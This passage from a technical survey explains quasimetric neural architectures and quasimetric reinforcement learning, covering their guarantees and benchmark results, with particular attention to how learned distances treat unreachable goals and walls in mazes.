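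A Wide Norm combines many simpler lengths by taking their average, or a mix of their average and maximum. To make it asymmetric, Pitis and colleagues split each coordinate of the difference into an increase and a decrease and give them separate weights. For example, an increase of 1 might add 1 to the distance while a decrease of 1 adds 5. Wide Norms are much faster than Deep Norms on large batches. In one timing test, computing all the distances among 2,048 items took about 2 milliseconds with a Wide Norm and 293 with a Deep Norm.

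A Metric Residual Network adds a symmetric part and an asymmetric part:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + maxᵢ (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y))⁺

φ and h are small networks, and the superscript + means that negative numbers are replaced with 0. The first term is a straight-line distance, and the second is the largest decrease, as in the four-room table. Liu and colleagues expected the first term, which is symmetric, to speed up learning and the second, which is asymmetric, to make the result accurate. They tested this on a square with a region where an agent could not move down, training on 20 pairs of points and testing on 10,000 others. The symmetric term alone could not approximate the distances well.

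Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, found errors in two of these designs that broke their guarantees. The original Deep Norm could output negative distances. The original Metric Residual Network squared its symmetric term, which breaks the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Both errors were easy to fix, and the fixes improved performance.

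The choice of inputs can also undo the guarantee. In the agent Liu and colleagues trained, the encoder for the goal also receives the current state, so the same goal can have a different vector for each starting state. The head still obeys the triangle inequality for any three vectors, but the estimates for three states may violate it because the same state can have different vectors in different estimates.

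### Interval Quasimetric Embeddings

Wang and Isola's own design has a head with almost no weights to train. It arranges each state's vector as a grid of k rows and l columns. For two grids u and v, row i contributes

dᵢ(u, v) = total length of the union over j of [uᵢⱼ, max(uᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ)]

Each column where v's number is larger than u's gives an interval from u's number to v's. Every other column gives an interval of length zero. The row contributes the total length that these intervals cover, with any overlap counted once.

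Take a single row with u = (0, 1, 5) and v = (2, 4, 3).

| Column | u | v | Interval from u to v | Interval from v to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | [0, 2] | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | [1, 4] | none |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | none | [3, 5] |
| Length covered | | | 4 | 2 |

From u to v, the intervals [0, 2] and [1, 4] have lengths 2 and 3, but they overlap between 1 and 2, so together they cover a length of 4, which is the distance. From v to u, the only interval is [3, 5], so the distance is 2.

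This obeys the triangle inequality because a trip from u to w that stops at v covers every point the direct trip covers. If the direct trip covers a point p, then in some column p lies between u's number and w's larger one. If v's number in that column is at least p, the interval from u to v covers p. Otherwise, the interval from v to w covers it. The total length of the two legs therefore can't be smaller than the length of the direct trip.

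The full distance combines the rows, either by adding them (IQE-sum) or by mixing their maximum and mean (IQE-maxmean). If a second row contributed 1 from u to v and 0 from v to u, IQE-sum would give 5 one way and 2 the other. Wang and Isola proved that IQE-maxmean can exactly represent any quasimetric on finitely many points, again provided all distances are finite. They also showed that Deep Norms and Wide Norms can do the same, contradicting earlier papers, including one of their own.

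*Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted average of the largest decrease and the mean decrease across coordinates. This head outperformed more elaborate ones in the paper's tests.

### Tests on directed graphs

*On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics* (Wang and Isola, 2022) contains the smallest test of whether building in the triangle inequality helps a network predict distances it hasn't seen. Wang and Isola trained networks on every distance between three points, a, b and c, except the one from a to c. By the triangle inequality, that distance had to be at most d(a, b) + d(b, c), which was 31, and at least d(a, b) − d(c, b), which was 28. Over 100 training runs, ordinary networks fitted the known distances well but often predicted values far outside this range. Straight-line embeddings couldn't fit even the known distances.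 Only the quasimetric network fitted them and stayed within the range.

That network was the Poisson Quasimetric Embedding, an earlier design. Each of its components has a maximum value, so the total distance has an upper bound. The interval design removes this bound.

They also proved that a broad class of methods, including very wide ordinary networks under certain training conditions, can fail badly on some quasimetrics. With probability about one half or more, the learned distances fit the training distances poorly, violate the triangle inequality by a large factor, or include negative values. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary networks can do much better on particular graphs.

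Pitis and colleagues ran larger tests on six graphs, three of them directed, with 123,000 to 391,000 nodes. For each graph they computed the shortest paths between 150,000 pairs of nodes, scaled the distances to average 50, and set aside 10,000 pairs for testing. The table gives the mean squared errors on the directed graphs after training on 50,000 pairs. For the Deep Norm, it shows the better of two versions.

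| Directed graph | Straight-line | Wide Norm | Deep Norm | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box around a grid | 22.2 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| 3D grid, three random moves removed at each cell | 22.0 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 25.5 |
| 3D grid, the same three moves removed everywhere | 211.8 | 177.1 | 157.7 | 252.7 |

The asymmetric heads beat straight-line distance on all three graphs, but the ordinary network was best on the first. On the last graph, where distances averaged 50, even the Deep Norm was typically off by about 12 or 13.

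Pitis and colleagues didn't test unreachable goals on any of these graphs. They assumed that the graph is connected and deleted any inaccessible parts of the randomly pruned grid. In the last graph, moves wrap around the sides of the grid, so an agent that can't step left can still reach the cells to its left by going right.

### What the networks predict when the distance is infinite

Wang and Isola did include unreachable pairs. Their first paper used three random graphs with 300 nodes each. About 67% of pairs had no path between them in two of the graphs, and about 3% in the third. The Poisson embedding had the lowest error on unseen pairs for almost all training set sizes. In the later paper, the interval embeddings were among the best on all three graphs.

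Their theory assumes finite distances because deep networks handle infinities poorly, and they suggest capping distances to satisfy this assumption. In the experiments, they instead trained on discounted distances with γ = 0.9, so the target for an unreachable pair was 0.

Their largest test used a real web graph of 685,230 pages and about 7.6 million links, where distance is the number of links a reader must follow. They trained on 2.5 million pairs and tested on 150,000. The table comes from the interval-embedding paper and uses the corrected versions of the earlier designs.

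| Network | Squared error on discounted distances (× 10⁻³) | Average error when a path exists | Average prediction when no path exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQE-sum | 1.1 | 1.3 | 118 |
| IQE-maxmean | 1.5 | 1.3 | 90 |
| Poisson embedding | 2.9 | 1.7 | 71 |
| Wide Norm | 3.5 | 1.8 | 125 |
| Deep Norm | 4.8 | 2.0 | 120 |
| Metric Residual Network | 6.9 | 2.5 | 130 |
| Ordinary network | 3.1 | 2.1 | 60 |
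| Best symmetric embedding | 17.6 | 7.5 | 54 |

The interval embeddings predicted finite distances most accurately and also gave large distances to unreachable pairs. The symmetric embedding did much worse, as expected in a graph with many one-way links. If page x links to page y but y has no path back to x, the discounted targets are 0.9 and 0. The symmetric embedding must give both directions the same value, and the best compromise is 0.45. This converts to about 7.6 links each way, whereas the true distances are one link and infinity.

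Training an ordinary network with a penalty for violating the triangle inequality helped little. The squared error fell from 3.1 to 2.8, and the average prediction for unreachable pairs rose only from 60 to 61.

The predictions in the last column are hard to interpret as distances. With γ = 0.9, a prediction of 60 links becomes 0.0018, and the target is 0. The squared error is about 0.000003, roughly a thousandth of the ordinary network's average. Training therefore did almost nothing to push the estimate beyond 60, and whether a network ended up at 60 or 130 probably depended mostly on its design. A prediction of 118 means only "very far or unreachable", like the last bin of the histogram in Search on the Replay Buffer, although here nobody chose the distance at which that category begins.

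A high average prediction for unreachable pairs also doesn't show by itself that a network can distinguish them from reachable ones. Another design in the same test, which multiplies the vectors from two separate encoders, predicted an average of about 270 billion links where no path existed, but its average error where a path did exist was about 250 billion. Setting a threshold requires knowing how much the predictions for reachable and unreachable pairs overlap, which averages don't show. For example, unreachable pairs with an average prediction of 118 could include some with a prediction of 5.

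These networks also had the advantage of training data that labelled unreachable pairs as unreachable. Most agents lack such labels, including any that learn from their own trajectories with future relabelling.

### Consistent estimates that are wrong

*Extending graph metrics to hyperspaces of vertex sets* (2026) calls path distance on a directed graph an "extended-quasi-metric" because it can be infinite. The heads described here, however, do finite arithmetic on finite vectors, so they output finite distances. The one exception in the web-graph test was a second version of the Poisson embedding, whose predictions for unreachable pairs overflowed the computer's number format. The encoder also produces a vector for a picture of a room that doesn't exist, so even a nonexistent goal gets a finite distance.

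The architecture guarantees that the estimates are consistent with one another, provided that each state keeps the same vector in every comparison. A correct estimate that a goal is far from one state can therefore raise the estimates for nearby goals. Suppose the network has learned that getting from C to B takes 100 steps and that A and B are 1 step apart in each direction. The estimate from C to A must then be at least 99, even if that pair never appeared in the data, because otherwise the estimates for the route from C to B through A would add up to less than 100.

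Consistency spreads errors in the same way. Suppose the network correctly estimates one step from A to B but wrongly estimates 2.6 steps from C to A. It must then estimate at most 3.6 steps from C to B. An ordinary network could still estimate 50 steps from C to B, and the contradiction would reveal an error. A quasimetric network can't produce that contradiction, so checking its estimates against each other can't reveal a wormhole (a false shortcut between distant states).

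A distance function can even obey the triangle inequality everywhere, fit every finite distance in the four rooms perfectly, and still get every unreachable pair wrong. One such function places the rooms on a line, with D at 0, A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3, and uses the ordinary distance between the points. It gives the correct number of steps for every reachable pair, including 1 from D to A, 2 from A to C and 3 from D to C. But it also gives 2 steps from C to A and 1 from A to D, though neither trip is possible.

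Data from trajectories can't rule out a distance of 0 between every pair of states. Steccanella and colleagues point out that if an agent went from one state to another in n steps, this shows only that the distance is at most n. Any estimate that is too short satisfies this limit, so the training objective has to push the estimates up. Quasimetric reinforcement learning does this by making distances as large as the observed steps allow.

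## Quasimetric reinforcement learning

Placing the four rooms on a line agrees with every step the agent has taken, but it leaves some distances undetermined. The distances from C to the other rooms could all rise to 20, or to 2,000, without contradicting the data. Wang and colleagues designed quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) to resolve this ambiguity. Training increases the estimated distances between all pairs of states, and only the recorded steps from one state to another limit how large those distances can become.

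### The objective

If every step costs 1, QRL looks for the quasimetric d that solves this problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random states s and goals g,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

The distance network is an interval embedding, so the triangle inequality holds automatically and needs no constraint of its own.

Wang and colleagues compare this to two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first, and the gap between the objects then equals its length. The links stand for recorded steps, and the constraint keeps them from stretching. Unlike physical space, a quasimetric usefully allows a link to hold in one direction only.

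To see why the maximum equals the shortest path, suppose the shortest path from s to g takes n steps. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) is at most the sum of the distances along that path, and each of those is at most 1, so d(s, g) ≤ n. The true temporal distance is itself a quasimetric that meets the constraints, and it reaches this limit for every pair. Any other permitted function is never higher and is lower for some pairs, so its average is lower as long as training samples those pairs.

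Steccanella and colleagues prove the same result by induction on path length. They add that, for a finite set of states, this is the textbook problem of finding all shortest paths in a graph, written as a linear programme. The table-filling procedure in the first section solves that problem by starting its distance estimates at infinity and lowering them as it finds paths. QRL can start from any estimates and raises them as far as the path lengths allow.

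Restricting the search to quasimetrics doesn't exclude any correct answer, because optimal goal-reaching costs always form a quasimetric. The converse, mentioned in the first section, is that every quasimetric d gives the optimal costs in some environment. One such environment lets the agent jump from any state x to any state y at a cost of d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, no detour costs less than the direct jump, so the optimal cost is d(x, y). *Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* (2016) gives the counterpart for graphs, which is that finite quasimetrics are exactly the shortest-path distances of finite directed graphs, with infinity allowed where there is no path.

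Q-learning would be the usual existing algorithm to combine with a quasimetric network, but the usual proof that it converges would no longer apply. Q-learning applies Bellman updates to a value for each state, action and goal, and goes through many intermediate values before it reaches the optimal ones. These intermediate values may violate the triangle inequality, like the distances of the half-trained agent in the first section, and a quasimetric network can't represent values that do. QRL avoids the problem by aiming at the optimal distances directly.

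### A real barrier and a missing record

In the one-way-door example, suppose the data contain every possible step. Each recorded step (A to B, B to A, B to C and D to A) means that the distance from its start to its end is at most 1, and the triangle inequality then gives upper limits for longer trips. The table shows the limits for six pairs, first with all the data and then without the step from B to C.

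| Pair | True distance | Limit from all the data | Limit without the step from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | none |
| A to C | 2 | 2 | none |
| D to C | 3 | 3 | none |
| C to A | ∞ | none | none |
| A to D | ∞ | none | none |

With complete data, QRL gives the correct distance for every pair of states. No path leads from C to A, so nothing limits that distance and QRL's objective pushes it towards infinity. The same happens by default for any pair without a connecting path, because QRL draws states and goals independently and so can train on such pairs. This is a real advance on hindsight relabelling with future states, which never trains the network on the pair from C to A and so leaves its output for that pair arbitrary.

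If the step from B to C is also removed from the data, the distances from A, B and D to C lose their limits and grow just as the distance from C to A does. The door still exists, but the agent never went through it, and C appears in the data only because some episodes started there. The agent therefore can't use the distances to distinguish a gap in the data from a real barrier. If it refused distant goals, it would be right to refuse A when it is in C but wrong to refuse C when it is in B.

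Failed attempts don't help either. Suppose the door from B to C is locked, and the agent pushes against it a thousand times. The data then contain a thousand steps from B to B. Each step imposes the constraint d(B, B) ≤ 1, which every quasimetric satisfies because d(B, B) is 0. Wang and colleagues note that these steps add nothing to the constraint term. The distance from B to C is therefore as free to grow as if the agent had never tried the door, although a person reading the log would draw very different conclusions in the two cases.

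An agent that can still explore can check its distance estimates by acting in the environment. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the estimated distance between two states is small but the agent has no record of a short path between them, it should test whether they are really close. The same idea would work for large estimated distances where some actions remain untried. An agent that learns from a fixed set of trajectories cannot run either test.

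Later work treats the gaps in different ways. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) points out that QRL applies its limits only to a sparse sample of steps, so the network has to infer how distances change along every other possible movement. The paper adds information about which movements are physically possible. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, which trains its distances with QRL's objective, deliberately treats gaps as barriers by using a classifier that labels any state unlike the recorded ones as unreachable. This caution suits picking waypoints, since a planner can usually find another one, but it would be a poor basis for telling someone that a goal is impossible.

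The push, like the limits, depends on which states the data covers. In Wang and colleagues' implementation, s is normally the first state of a random recorded step and g is the second state of another. If every episode ended as soon as the agent entered C, no recorded step would begin there, so C would never serve as s and nothing would directly push A away from it. Similarly, D could serve as a goal only if the agent had stayed in D for a step. Nonexistent goals, such as a picture of a fifth room, never come up as g, so neither the push nor the constraint acts on them.

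### How far the push goes in practice

Pushing distances towards infinity causes trouble in practice. Wang and colleagues found that maximising the raw distances tended to inflate the weights in the network's last layers, which often slowed training. They therefore maximise the average of a transformed distance:

φ(d) = −100 · softplus(5 − d/100), where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ).

The slope of φ at distance d, 1/(1 + e^(d/100 − 5)), is the weight of the push on a pair that is currently d steps apart. The last column of the table gives how much more φ would increase if the distance grew to infinity.

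| Current distance | Weight of the push | Increase in φ still available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 501 |
| 100 | 0.982 | 402 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003 |

The paper calls φ convex, but its slope falls as the distance grows, so it is concave. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) describes the transform as damping large distances. Wang and colleagues liken it to a discount factor, which also makes distant goals count for less in training. Unlike a network that learns discounted values, QRL still outputs an ordinary number of steps, and the transform only weakens the training pressure to raise that number as it grows.

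The push never quite reaches zero, so the distance of an unreachable pair never settles at a final value. If plain gradient ascent acted on the distance alone, then beyond about 500 steps, each additional 230 steps of distance would take about ten times as much training as the previous 230. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because all pairs share the same weights and the optimiser rescales its updates. But an unreachable pair still ends up at some large finite distance, say 800 steps, which depends on how long training ran, how often the pair came up and what else the network was learning.

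The push on the estimate for a reachable goal 1,000 steps away fades in the same way, so that estimate may also stop at 800. The designer chooses the distance at which this confusion begins. For robot-arm tasks with episodes of 50 steps, Wang and colleagues used a version of φ whose weight falls to half at 15 steps and to 0.03 at 50. Steccanella and colleagues replace φ in one of their methods with a term that stops pushing at 500 steps, and *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* specifies a transform whose push almost vanishes within about a step of 500. All of these work much like the last bin in Search on the Replay Buffer.

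The constraint is also looser in practice than in theory. QRL only requires the average squared overshoot, max(d(s, s′) − 1, 0)², to be at most ε², rather than requiring d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step. The experiments used ε = 0.25. A multiplier λ weights the penalty, increasing while the average is above ε² and decreasing while it is below.

If all steps overshoot equally, each can measure 1.25 instead of 1, making every distance 25% too long. This does little harm because the order of the distances stays the same. But the limit applies to an average, so it also allows a few large errors. If only one recorded step in 1,000 goes through a certain door and all the others are exact, the distance through that door can reach 8.9 steps without breaking the limit. If the door accounts for one recorded step in 100,000, the distance can reach about 80.

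The maximisation also favours errors of this kind. If a single door joins two halves of a building, overestimating the distance through it raises the estimated distance for about half of all pairs of locations, and the penalty is tiny if the door rarely appears in the data. A rarely used route can therefore begin to look like a barrier even while it is still in the data.

### What the guarantees cover

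Wang and colleagues prove two results about recovering the optimal distances. The first is the exact result above, in which the maximisation is over all quasimetrics. It holds for the states and goals sampled during training, so it needs good coverage.

The second result covers networks that can closely approximate any quasimetric. It allows the learned distance for each recorded step to be too large by up to ε. Learned distances should then lie between (1 + ε)d\* − √ε and (1 + ε)d\*, where d\* is the true distance. When each step adds 1 to the true distance, the proof limits the chance that a random pair's learned distance falls outside this range to √ε times the average true distance.

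The limit on that chance is informative only when ε is very small. With ε = 0.25 and an average distance of 100 steps, the limit is 50, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. At the same distance, a limit of 0.1 would require an ε of one in a million. The theorem is good evidence that the method has the right objective, but it gives no error rate for the networks in the experiments.

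The theorem's assumptions also exclude unreachable goals. It requires the state space to be compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges) and the optimal value to be continuous. A continuous function on a compact space is bounded, so every distance must be finite. Wang and colleagues say that this is the purpose of the two assumptions. Giammarino and Qureshi assume directly that the optimal value is finite for every feasible state and goal.

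The four rooms fail this condition. Strictly speaking, the original problem has no solution there, because Wang and colleagues define quasimetrics as finite, and any finite answer can be improved by slightly increasing the distance from C to A. If infinite distances are allowed, the distance from C to A makes the average over all pairs infinite, even if the distance from A to B is wrongly 0.5. The average can no longer identify the right function. The second theorem's limit on errors is a multiple of the average true distance, so it becomes infinite too. One unreachable pair that training can sample therefore removes the guarantee for all the others.

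The pair-by-pair part of the proof still holds. No permitted function exceeds the true distance for any pair, so with exact constraints the estimated distance to a reachable goal is never greater than the distance along the recorded paths. QRL may well handle unreachable pairs correctly in practice, since training pushes them far apart. This is reasonable to expect, but the theorems don't prove it.

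The method also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. If the agent got through the door from B only once in ten tries, a single success in the data would still cap the distance from B to C at one step.

### From distances to actions

QRL trains a second network to predict how an action will change the encoder's vector for the current state. The agent can then choose an action by comparing the distance from each predicted vector to the goal's vector.

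The triangle inequality limits how much prediction errors can affect these comparisons. If the predicted vector and the true next vector are at most δ apart in both directions, their distances to any goal differ by at most δ, because going through the other vector adds at most δ. An accurate one-step prediction therefore gives nearly the same distance to every goal as the true next vector would, even though training only checks predictions on single steps.

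The agent has no way to decline a goal, because it uses the estimated distances to rank its actions and never compares them with a threshold. If one action leads to a state an estimated 899 steps from the goal and the others lead to states 900 steps away, it takes the first, even if both numbers only reflect where the training push toward larger distances faded.

### MountainCar

The most detailed test used MountainCar, a standard problem in which an agent must drive a car to the top of a hill. Gravity makes many trips much easier in one direction than the other. A state consists of the car's position and velocity, and Wang and colleagues divided each into 160 values, giving 25,600 states, so that they could compute the exact distances. The training data were about 200,000 steps from an agent that acted at random.

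They tested each agent from all 25,600 starting states with a limit of 200 steps. One task was to reach the top of the hill. The other used nine different target states, and an agent succeeded if it reached a small neighbourhood of the target. Scores are scaled so that a planner with a perfect model of the environment gets 100. The table compares the agents trained for many goals with two planners.

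| Method | Top of the hill | Nine states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelled goals | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| The same with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Planner limited to recorded steps | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| Planner with full knowledge | 100 | 100 |

(Contrastive RL estimates values for the policy that produced the data, here the random driver, instead of the best policy.)

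The symmetric distance did as well as QRL on the hilltop but scored 12 points lower on the nine states. Steccanella and Jonsson (2023) found in *Asymmetric Norms to Approximate the Minimum Action Distance* that a symmetric distance ends up equal to the smaller of the two true distances between a pair of states. With a symmetric distance, QRL's objective would produce the same line in the four rooms as at the end of the previous section, because the recorded step from B to C would limit the distance to 1 in both directions.

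QRL scored 85.6 and relabelled Q-learning scored 22.1, but most of this gap seems to come from the quasimetric network, because Q-learning with such a network scored 85.5. Wang and colleagues found that QRL learned faster and captured finer detail in the distances, but this made no visible difference to the score on this task.

The planner limited to recorded steps is the most useful comparison for missing data. It scored 75.9 on the nine states, so gaps in the data lowered its score by about 24 points. QRL learned from the same steps and scored 85.6, so it must have bridged some of the gaps. Presumably this is because similar states get similar vectors, so a limit learned from one step carries over to neighbouring, unrecorded steps. This helps in MountainCar, where a small change in position or speed rarely changes what the car can do. The same smoothing might lead a trained network to bridge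 the missing step from B to C, but it could also hide a real barrier where a small change matters, as between the two sides of a locked door.

### Mazes and robot arms

In the maze2d benchmark, an agent moves through one of three simulated mazes, and a score of 100 matches a hand-coded controller. With random goals, QRL averaged 163, against 151 for Contrastive RL and 57 for MSG, which trained an ensemble of 64 value networks on relabelled goals. With one fixed goal per maze, QRL averaged 142, although in the smallest maze it did worse than both Contrastive RL and a version of MSG that didn't use relabelled goals. QRL's policy was also trained with an extra term that rewards imitating the data, so the scores don't measure the learned distances alone.

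The distances were also useful outside QRL's policy. The planner MPPI, which tries out many random action sequences in a model, averaged 22 on random goals with the maze's true dynamics and 61 with QRL's learned dynamics and distances.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents from scratch on simulated robot arms. QRL matched Contrastive RL's final success rate with about a fifth of the experience when pushing an object, and a little over a third when sliding one. A continuous-action counterpart of Q-learning with the same kind of quasimetric network did badly on these tasks. This comparison is better evidence for QRL's objective itself than the near tie in MountainCar. QRL also did well when given only camera images, which hide part of the state and so break the assumption that outcomes are certain.

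The goals in the sliding task probably match no state the robot can be in, though the task wasn't designed to test this. They specify where the object should end up and set every other number to zero, including those that describe the arm. The agent still learned to slide the object to the right place. A system that rejected all goals with no matching state would probably have rejected every goal in this task.

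### What the scores leave out

The scores in all these experiments measure how often or how quickly the agent reached its goal, so they can't show whether the distances identify impossible goals. In MountainCar, for example, if a target is out of reach from some starting state, every agent uses up its 200 steps there and gets the same result, whether its network estimated 30 steps or 3,000.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the estimates for unreachable pairs overlap with those for distant reachable pairs. This measurement is also missing from the web-graph test. They had the exact MountainCar distances needed for it, but they compared learned and true distances only visually, in colour maps. In these maps, QRL reproduced the boundaries between near and far states better than the other methods.

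Steccanella and colleagues later measured the accuracy of QRL's distances. Their own method, which also learns from states several steps apart on a trajectory, was more accurate in every environment they tried. They measured accuracy by how closely the learned distances correlate with the true ones and how steady the ratio between them is. Neither measure is defined for infinite distances, so neither can be used on the unreachable pairs of states on which a reachability test would depend. For their standard mazes, they computed true distances only between positions connected by a path. One of their grid worlds does contain unreachable pairs, because the agent can pick up a key but never put it down, and so can't return to any state without the key.

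## Learned distances in mazes and the problem of ignored walls

The smoothing that probably helped QRL bridge gaps in its MountainCar data can produce badly wrong distances in a maze. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but getting from one to the other may take hundreds of steps or be impossible.

### The OGBench tasks

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark on which researchers now compare most of these methods. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets, and agents learn only from the recorded trajectories. In the maze tasks, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot has to reach a given place in a medium, large or giant maze. The "navigate" datasets contain long trips to random places. The "stitch" datasets contain only trips of at most four maze cells, and the agent may have to join up to eight of them. The "explore"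 datasets contain random wandering. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm rearranges cubes or, in the "scene" task, handles a cube, a drawer and a window. Buttons lock and unlock the drawer and the window.

Each task has five pairs of start and goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. Park and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can solve from the data, because an unsolvable task doesn't help to compare methods. The score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent can recognise an impossible goal. Even the locks in the scene task don't make any goal unreachable, since pressing the button again opens them. In one maze, though, a random teleporter can send the agent to a dead end. The agents in this section use their values only to rank actions or subgoals, so they attempt every goal.

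### Value that leaks through walls

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that different agents had learned from stitch data for the ant in the large maze. One agent, GCIVL, learns discounted values with an ordinary network. It assigned high values to places that are close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. Kang and colleagues call this *overgeneralization*.

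Learned distances can ignore walls because an ordinary network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival. A point 5 steps from the goal on the same side should have a value of 0.95. A point just across the wall, 300 steps from the goal by the path around it, should have a value of 0.05. The network's output therefore has to drop from 0.95 to 0.05 across the thickness of the wall. If the network smooths the drop and gives the second point a value of 0.5, the implied distance is about 69 steps instead of 300.

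If there is a way round the wall, 69 steps is an underestimate, but the goal is still reachable. The main harm is that the agent may walk into the wall. If there is no way round, the correct value is 0, and the leak causes a false acceptance at any threshold above 69 steps.

Missing training pairs don't fully explain the leak. The default settings draw 30% of the training goals at random from the whole dataset, so Bellman updates do include pairs of points on opposite sides of a wall. GCIVL's loss penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high, by a factor of nine at the setting Kang and colleagues use for mazes. This asymmetry teaches the network the value of good actions rather than average ones, but it probably also helps leaks persist, because an estimate that is too high quickly raises neighbouring estimates and is corrected slowly.

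### Swapping the network and the objective

QRL's map of the same maze shows no leak. QRL uses an interval embedding where GCIVL uses an ordinary network, and it pushes distances up instead of using Bellman updates. Kang and colleagues swapped these parts to find out which one prevented the leak.

| Training objective | Ordinary network | Interval embedding |
|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | Value leaks through walls | Leak reduced |
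| QRL | Unstable, no usable values | No visible leak |

First, they found that the architecture reduces the leak. This is probably because the triangle inequality spreads a correct large estimate to nearby points on the same side of the wall.

The failure of QRL with an ordinary network is less informative, because without the triangle inequality, the limits on recorded steps don't limit longer distances, and the objective can keep increasing them. The objective also seems to matter in mazes, since GCIVL with an interval embedding still scored lower there than QRL.

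Their second finding is that QRL's objective fails in manipulation tasks. QRL succeeded 5% of the time with one cube, 1% with two and 5% in the scene task, while GCIVL with an ordinary network succeeded 53%, 36% and 42% of the time. GCIVL with an interval embedding tended to do worse than with an ordinary network, but its success rates didn't fall as low as QRL's, so Kang and colleagues blame the objective. That conclusion may be too strong, because when Park and colleagues gave agents camera images of the one-cube task instead of exact positions, QRL succeeded 41% of the time, although this varied widely between training runs. The objective can therefore work on this task, and it isn't clear why it fails with exact positions.

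The maps also don't always match the scores. On the dataset that Kang and colleagues mapped, GCIVL's values leaked and QRL's didn't, yet both agents succeeded 18% of the time. To reach a goal, an agent needs both a good estimate of distance and a policy that can coordinate eight leg joints, so success on reachable goals measures the distances only indirectly. The score can be low because the policy is poor, even if the distances are right, and a high score doesn't show that they would be right for a goal with no path to it.

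Kang and colleagues also use a more direct measure, which is how often the later of two states on an expert's path to the goal has the higher value. A perfect value function scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In some mazes, the scores of ordinary networks fall toward 0.5 as γ approaches 1, although giant mazes need a γ above 0.995 because the trips are long. This measure needs a path to the goal, so it can't be used on closed-off goals either.

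A direct test would be fairly easy to build because OGBench is simulated and comes with tools for changing the data. Researchers could seal off part of a maze, record trajectories on both sides of the barrier, and compare the estimates for sealed-off goals with those for goals that are distant but reachable.

### One encoder for the state and another for the goal

Kang and colleagues wanted a network that would reduce leaks without the interval embedding's losses in manipulation. Their Latent Alignment Network (LAN) computes

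V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖,

where φ_S encodes the current state and φ_G encodes the goal. With a single encoder, this would be the symmetric straight-line distance from the section on network design. With two encoders, each state has one vector as a starting point and another as a goal, so the distance from B to C can differ from the distance from C to B. The triangle inequality need not hold.

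Their full agent, LAVL, adds a penalty on sudden changes in value and a two-level policy, in which one part picks subgoals and the other moves towards them. It had the best score on 20 of 22 datasets. The table gives success rates in per cent. HIQL has a similar two-level policy but uses an ordinary network.

| Task | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant mazes (average) | 0 | 22 | 21 | 85 |
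| One cube | 53 | 5 | 15 | 83 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 1 | 6 | 42 |
| Scene | 42 | 5 | 38 | 88 |

These are large gains, but LAN has a weakness that the tasks can't reveal. In the one-way-door example, suppose LAN correctly estimates 0 steps from C to C, 1 from B to C and 1 from B to A. These estimates are the lengths of three straight lines, which join φ_S(C) to φ_G(C), φ_G(C) to φ_S(B), and φ_S(B) to φ_G(A). Together they form a route of length 2 from φ_S(C) to φ_G(A). The direct line can't be longer than this route, so LAN must estimate at most 2 steps from C to A. This is a false acceptance, because the agent can never get from C to A.

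The same argument works for any goal. If LAN correctly estimates 0 steps from C to itself and 1 step from B to C, then moving from B to C can increase the estimated distance to a goal by at most 1. If an agent drops a cup and it shatters, the state shown in a photograph of the intact cup should become unreachable, but LAN's estimated distance to it can increase by at most 1.

The penalty on sudden changes biases the values in the same direction. It applies whenever a recorded step changes the value of a random goal by more than a limit δ, which is between 1 and 2. At γ = 0.999, with a reward of −1 per step, going through the door from B to C should change the value of A from −1 to −1,000. The penalty applies to this jump even though it is correct. In a maze where the robot can always turn round, no step causes such a jump, so the penalty does little harm and can help. In one giant maze, it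 raised the point's success rate from 35% to 95%.

### Limiting the slope of the distance

Another way to improve the distances is to constrain how fast they can change from place to place. Giammarino and Qureshi derive such a constraint by treating time as continuous. If an agent moves for a short time Δt, its distance to the goal can fall by at most Δt, and the best action makes it fall by exactly that much. As Δt shrinks towards zero, this becomes

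min over actions a of ∇ₛd(s, g) · f(s, a) = −1,

where f(s, a) is the velocity that the action produces and ∇ₛd is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest. Now suppose that the agent can move in every direction at speed 1. The best action then goes straight down the slope, and the condition becomes the Eikonal equation:

‖∇ₛd(s, g)‖ = 1.

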